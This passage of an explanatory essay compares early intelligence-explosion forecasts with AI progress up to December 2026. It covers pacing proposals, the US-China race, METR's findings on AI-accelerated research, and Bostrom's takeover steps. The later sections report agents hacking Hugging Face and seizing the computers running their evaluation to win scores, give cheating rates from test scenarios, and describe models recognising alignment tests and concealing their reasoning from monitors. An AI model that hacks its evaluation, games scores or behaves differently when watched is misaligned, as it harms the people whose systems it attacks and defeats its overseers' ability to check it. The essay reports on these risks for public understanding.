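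The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, thinks the effect is much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the company's other research continues, though he says this is probably a slight underestimate.

Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's promises. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout takeoff would delay the complete automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei also wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. That would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

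These are medians from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty. If they are roughly right, Anthropic loses little of its lead by delaying six weeks, and safety researchers gain little extra time. A longer delay would give researchers more time, but a company that delayed alone would lose more ground to its competitors. This explains why Amodei wants a law that binds his competitors, but it also makes his critics suspicious of the law. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race whose speed he proposes to regulate.

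### Is the American lead worth keeping?

An American law would not bind China. For this reason, Donald Trump has refused to slow down and, as Kumari reports, said that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei would slow down a little but agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves but doubts that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei says. He asks how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy, engineers and alliances also matter. He also asks why the United States would still be able to control an AI powerful enough to make all of these irrelevant.

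Anyone who wants to use AI to dominate the world needs a system strong enough to defeat a nuclear power but still obedient to its owners. Such a system may be possible, since an AI could be very good at designing weapons and have no plans of its own. But a government would have to recognise that it had built one and stop developing more powerful AI while its rivals were still trying to catch up.

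A lead could also give a country time to work on safety. Mowshowitz thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. Both could be right, since a lead of a year would allow months of extra testing but not a decade of research. Lifland, one of the sharpest critics of the race, would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing anyway, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing, so even he thinks that losing could be worse than racing.

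Such a deal depends on trust, which the pursuit of a lead tends to destroy. In the Oxford model's simplest two-team case, halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the American lead. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called his plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

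China has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it permanently behind, and the United States has little reason to give up its lead before it can check that China is complying. The AI Futures Project proposes that both countries pause the most advanced research for a couple of years, with elaborate measures to catch cheating, as described in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. So far the White House has taken a much smaller step, towards a hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other.

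## How do the early predictions compare with how AI has developed?

The early writers were right that machines would start to help build better machines, but much else has happened differently from what they predicted. AI began to speed up its own development before it could match people at every kind of intellectual work. None of the leading companies has pulled far ahead of the others, and their systems have broken rules openly while far too weak to dominate anyone. As of December 2026, nobody has built a superintelligence or gained a decisive strategic advantage, so step 4 and the worst of step 5 remain untested.

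### Dates

Good's dates were decades too early, while Vinge and Bostrom may still turn out to be right.

| Forecast | What it predicted | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1978 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | Such a machine within the twentieth century, more likely than not | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | About four years left |
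| Bostrom, 1997 | A case for superintelligence by 2033, which he later rated below 50% | About seven years left |

Most experts who gave an opinion in those decades expected human-level AI to take much longer. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a vote at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 thought machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 thought machines would never be able to.

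Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. A straight line between the first two dates gives a chance of about 19% by the end of 2026 and 28% by 2030. If human-level AI arrived in the next few years, it would be earlier than the median respondent expected, but not shockingly early.

Müller and Bostrom contacted 549 people, but only 170 replied, and two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences the two had organised. Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, 29 replied, and their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050. On average, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8% if human-level AI were built, compared with 18% for all respondents.

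Survey respondents also chose the kinds of research they thought would contribute most. The most common choice was cognitive science, at 48%, and 40% chose artificial neural networks, the method behind all of today's leading systems. So even experts whose predicted dates prove accurate may have expected a different kind of AI.

More recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened.

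| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
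| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd also found that events had moved 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, whose timeline many readers had thought implausibly fast.

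Todd's scoring covers a short period and relies heavily on tests with clear right answers, where AI has improved fastest. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

### Step 1: no single human level

AI now exceeds the best people at some intellectual work but does other work badly. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one of Anthropic's mathematicians announced in November 2026 that the company's model Claude had helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same month, METR published the results of asking AI models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).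 The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Much of this unevenness comes from how companies train AI. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and the training rewards its successes. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but is harder to apply to choosing a promising research question. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

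AI agents also perform unevenly on work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents can complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. They succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them.

These figures are much lower than METR's tests would suggest. On METR's new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models succeed half the time at work that takes skilled people up to 27 hours. At OpenAI, they succeed slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut problems over messy real jobs, and that the gap between the two is growing. He is probably right that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in an ordinary job. But OpenAI's figure doubled in seven months,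 so real work is also changing quickly.

The early writers' mistake about human level matters because AI could develop dangerous abilities before it reaches human level overall. For example, it could become an outstanding hacker while it was still poor at managing a project. People may also never agree on when AI reached human level, which makes the date a poor trigger for safety measures.

### Step 2: has an intelligence explosion begun?

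Good expected an intelligence explosion to start with a machine that surpassed people at everything. Instead, AI began to speed up AI research while it still had obvious weaknesses, as supporters of a smooth takeoff had predicted.

In mathematics, AI moved quickly through the top of the human range. It reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and fourteen months later OpenAI announced that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize. This fits Yudkowsky's view that steady progress would soon take AI from ordinary ability to beyond the best human minds. But fourteen months is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition, and this progress was in one subject.

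In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured a broader trend for METR. They estimate an AI's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. If that continued, a horizon of 27 hours would become nearly seven working weeks by late 2027.

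The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

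A constant doubling time means fast growth but not an intelligence explosion, in which each doubling would take less time than the last. The current doubling time is shorter than earlier estimates of four to seven months. This is some evidence that growth is accelerating, but it doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence about the cause. Four researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. They found that since October 2025, its models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, that year's progress would have taken about two years.

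METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough may have started it but could not explain why it lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR's best guess was that AI use in research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* notes that people still ran the process and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

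Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. AI improves because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. The growth of computing power did not accelerate, so algorithms had to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. If each had supplied half of the old progress, algorithms would now have to improve three times as fast (½ + ½ × 3 = 2).

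Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as thought. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so tripling output with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Good ideas also become harder to find. Allowing for that, Cotra estimates that AI may be making researchers about ten times as fast, and that superintelligence could arrive within a year if each speed-up leads to further speed-ups.

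In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure, about twelve times. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). Cotra's calculation also assumes that extra thinking can partly replace experiments, but Whitfill and Wu could not determine from their data whether it can.

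There are other reasons for doubt. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders must rely on METR's judgement. One of the report's authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, according to Mother Jones. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison.

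The change might also have been mainly a jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, acknowledges that, on public models alone, one can argue that progress jumped with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise continued as before. METR's scores for unreleased models are evidence against a jump alone. But in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter found that a jump followed by progress at about 1.6 times the old rate also fits the data well. With only a few models since the change, it's hard to tell how much of it was a jump and how much was a faster rate of progress.

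OpenAI's data point to a smaller effect. Mother Jones reports that, on a similar measure, the company found that its models were improving only slightly faster. Its researchers still value their agents highly. Asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, they gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing power.

So there is good evidence for the feedback that Good described, but not yet for an explosion. The pace of progress could double once and then stay at the new level. To show that progress will keep accelerating, researchers need to know whether each gain makes the next one come sooner, which the earlier estimates of r tried to establish. A year of data from one company is too little to show this. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months but was not confident that it had identified every possible obstacle.

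Forecasters who study the same evidence still disagree. Kokotajlo now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research by then not far below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

### Step 3: how far ahead is the leader?

No company seems to have a large lead in published models. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. If AI time horizons (the length of task a system can do) double every 3.6 months, a three-month lead makes them about 1.8 times as long, and a lead of six to twelve months makes them three to ten times as long. These are serious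 advantages for a business or an army, but tiny compared with what the early writers imagined.

Comparisons of published models leave out models that companies have not released. METR found that Anthropic had three internal models better than any public model. Their training ended between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. dprkay compared two internal models with public ones of the same date and estimated a gap of only about three weeks of progress. The gap for the newest model could be larger, and Anthropic had earlier held back Mythos for about four months.

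Companies can also give their own models far more computing power than customers can buy, so the same model may accomplish much more inside the company. But this does not show that one company is far ahead of another. OpenAI and Google have unreleased models too, and nobody outside the companies can compare all of them.

Step 3 could still happen if one company's progress accelerated and its rivals' did not. If Anthropic and a competitor started level, and Anthropic made two years of progress each calendar year while the competitor made one, Anthropic's lead would grow by a year of progress every year. The difference between METR's findings at Anthropic and OpenAI's own figures suggests this is possible. But rivals can hire the leader's staff or copy its methods, which would shrink the gap.

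### Step 4: could any system take control?

No AI has had a large enough lead to test this step. The most relevant evidence concerns hacking, one of Bostrom's six superpowers. Mother Jones reports that leading models have become extremely good at it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face.

The attack on Hugging Face provides little evidence about whether an AI could dominate the world. An AI that can attack companies is dangerous, but to have Bostrom's hacking superpower it would have to outdo all the world's defenders combined.

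AI's economic power has also grown more slowly than its abilities. AI has solved famous mathematical problems without any visible effect on world output. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations take time to adopt new technology. But slow adoption is only limited reassurance about step 4 because, as Kokotajlo argued, an AI might be able to seize control before it had changed much of the economy.

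### Step 5: goals from training

Bostrom's best-known examples involve designers who give a machine the wrong instruction, such as to make paperclips or make people smile. Today's developers train a neural network to predict a vast amount of human text, then reward it for responses that people or automatic checks approve of, rather than writing its goals in code.

As a result, AI usually understands what people mean. A modern chatbot would understand that someone who asked for more smiles did not want paralysed faces. An AI is therefore less likely to cause disaster by taking instructions too literally, but this doesn't solve the alignment problem, because a system can understand what its makers want and still do something else.

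Training also creates a problem that resembles Bostrom's. Developers reward what they can measure, and models have tended to put a good score ahead of their designers' wishes. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and took over the computers running their evaluation, they behaved much like Omohundro's imaginary chess robot, which would break into other machines to win more games. Omohundro predicted this kind of behaviour well, though he expected it from a system with a single clear goal.

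Some models cheat far more often than others. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), which covers 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Developers may have learned to reduce cheating, or some models may recognise the tests and behave better in them.

These systems misbehaved while they were weak, and people caught them, whereas the treacherous turn predicts that an AI will behave well until it is strong. Developers therefore have a chance to learn by trial and error, as Adamczewski thought they would if progress was gradual, and there are signs that they are doing so. According to OpenAI, the time its staff spent on safety and alignment research rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and grew faster after the Hugging Face attack.

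The failures do not rule out a treacherous turn later. The systems that people caught were mostly trying to get high scores, and a system with longer-term plans would have more reason to hide its behavior.

Models already have some of the abilities they would need to hide such plans. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. Leading models are also getting better at solving hard problems without writing out their reasoning and at controlling, when asked, what their written reasoning reveals. The institute did not show that any of these models had a lasting goal of gaining power. But as Bostrom warned, a good test result is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested.

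In October 2026, in its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the success of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates research. If the models keep improving at their present pace, METR's main reason for judging the risk low will not hold for long.
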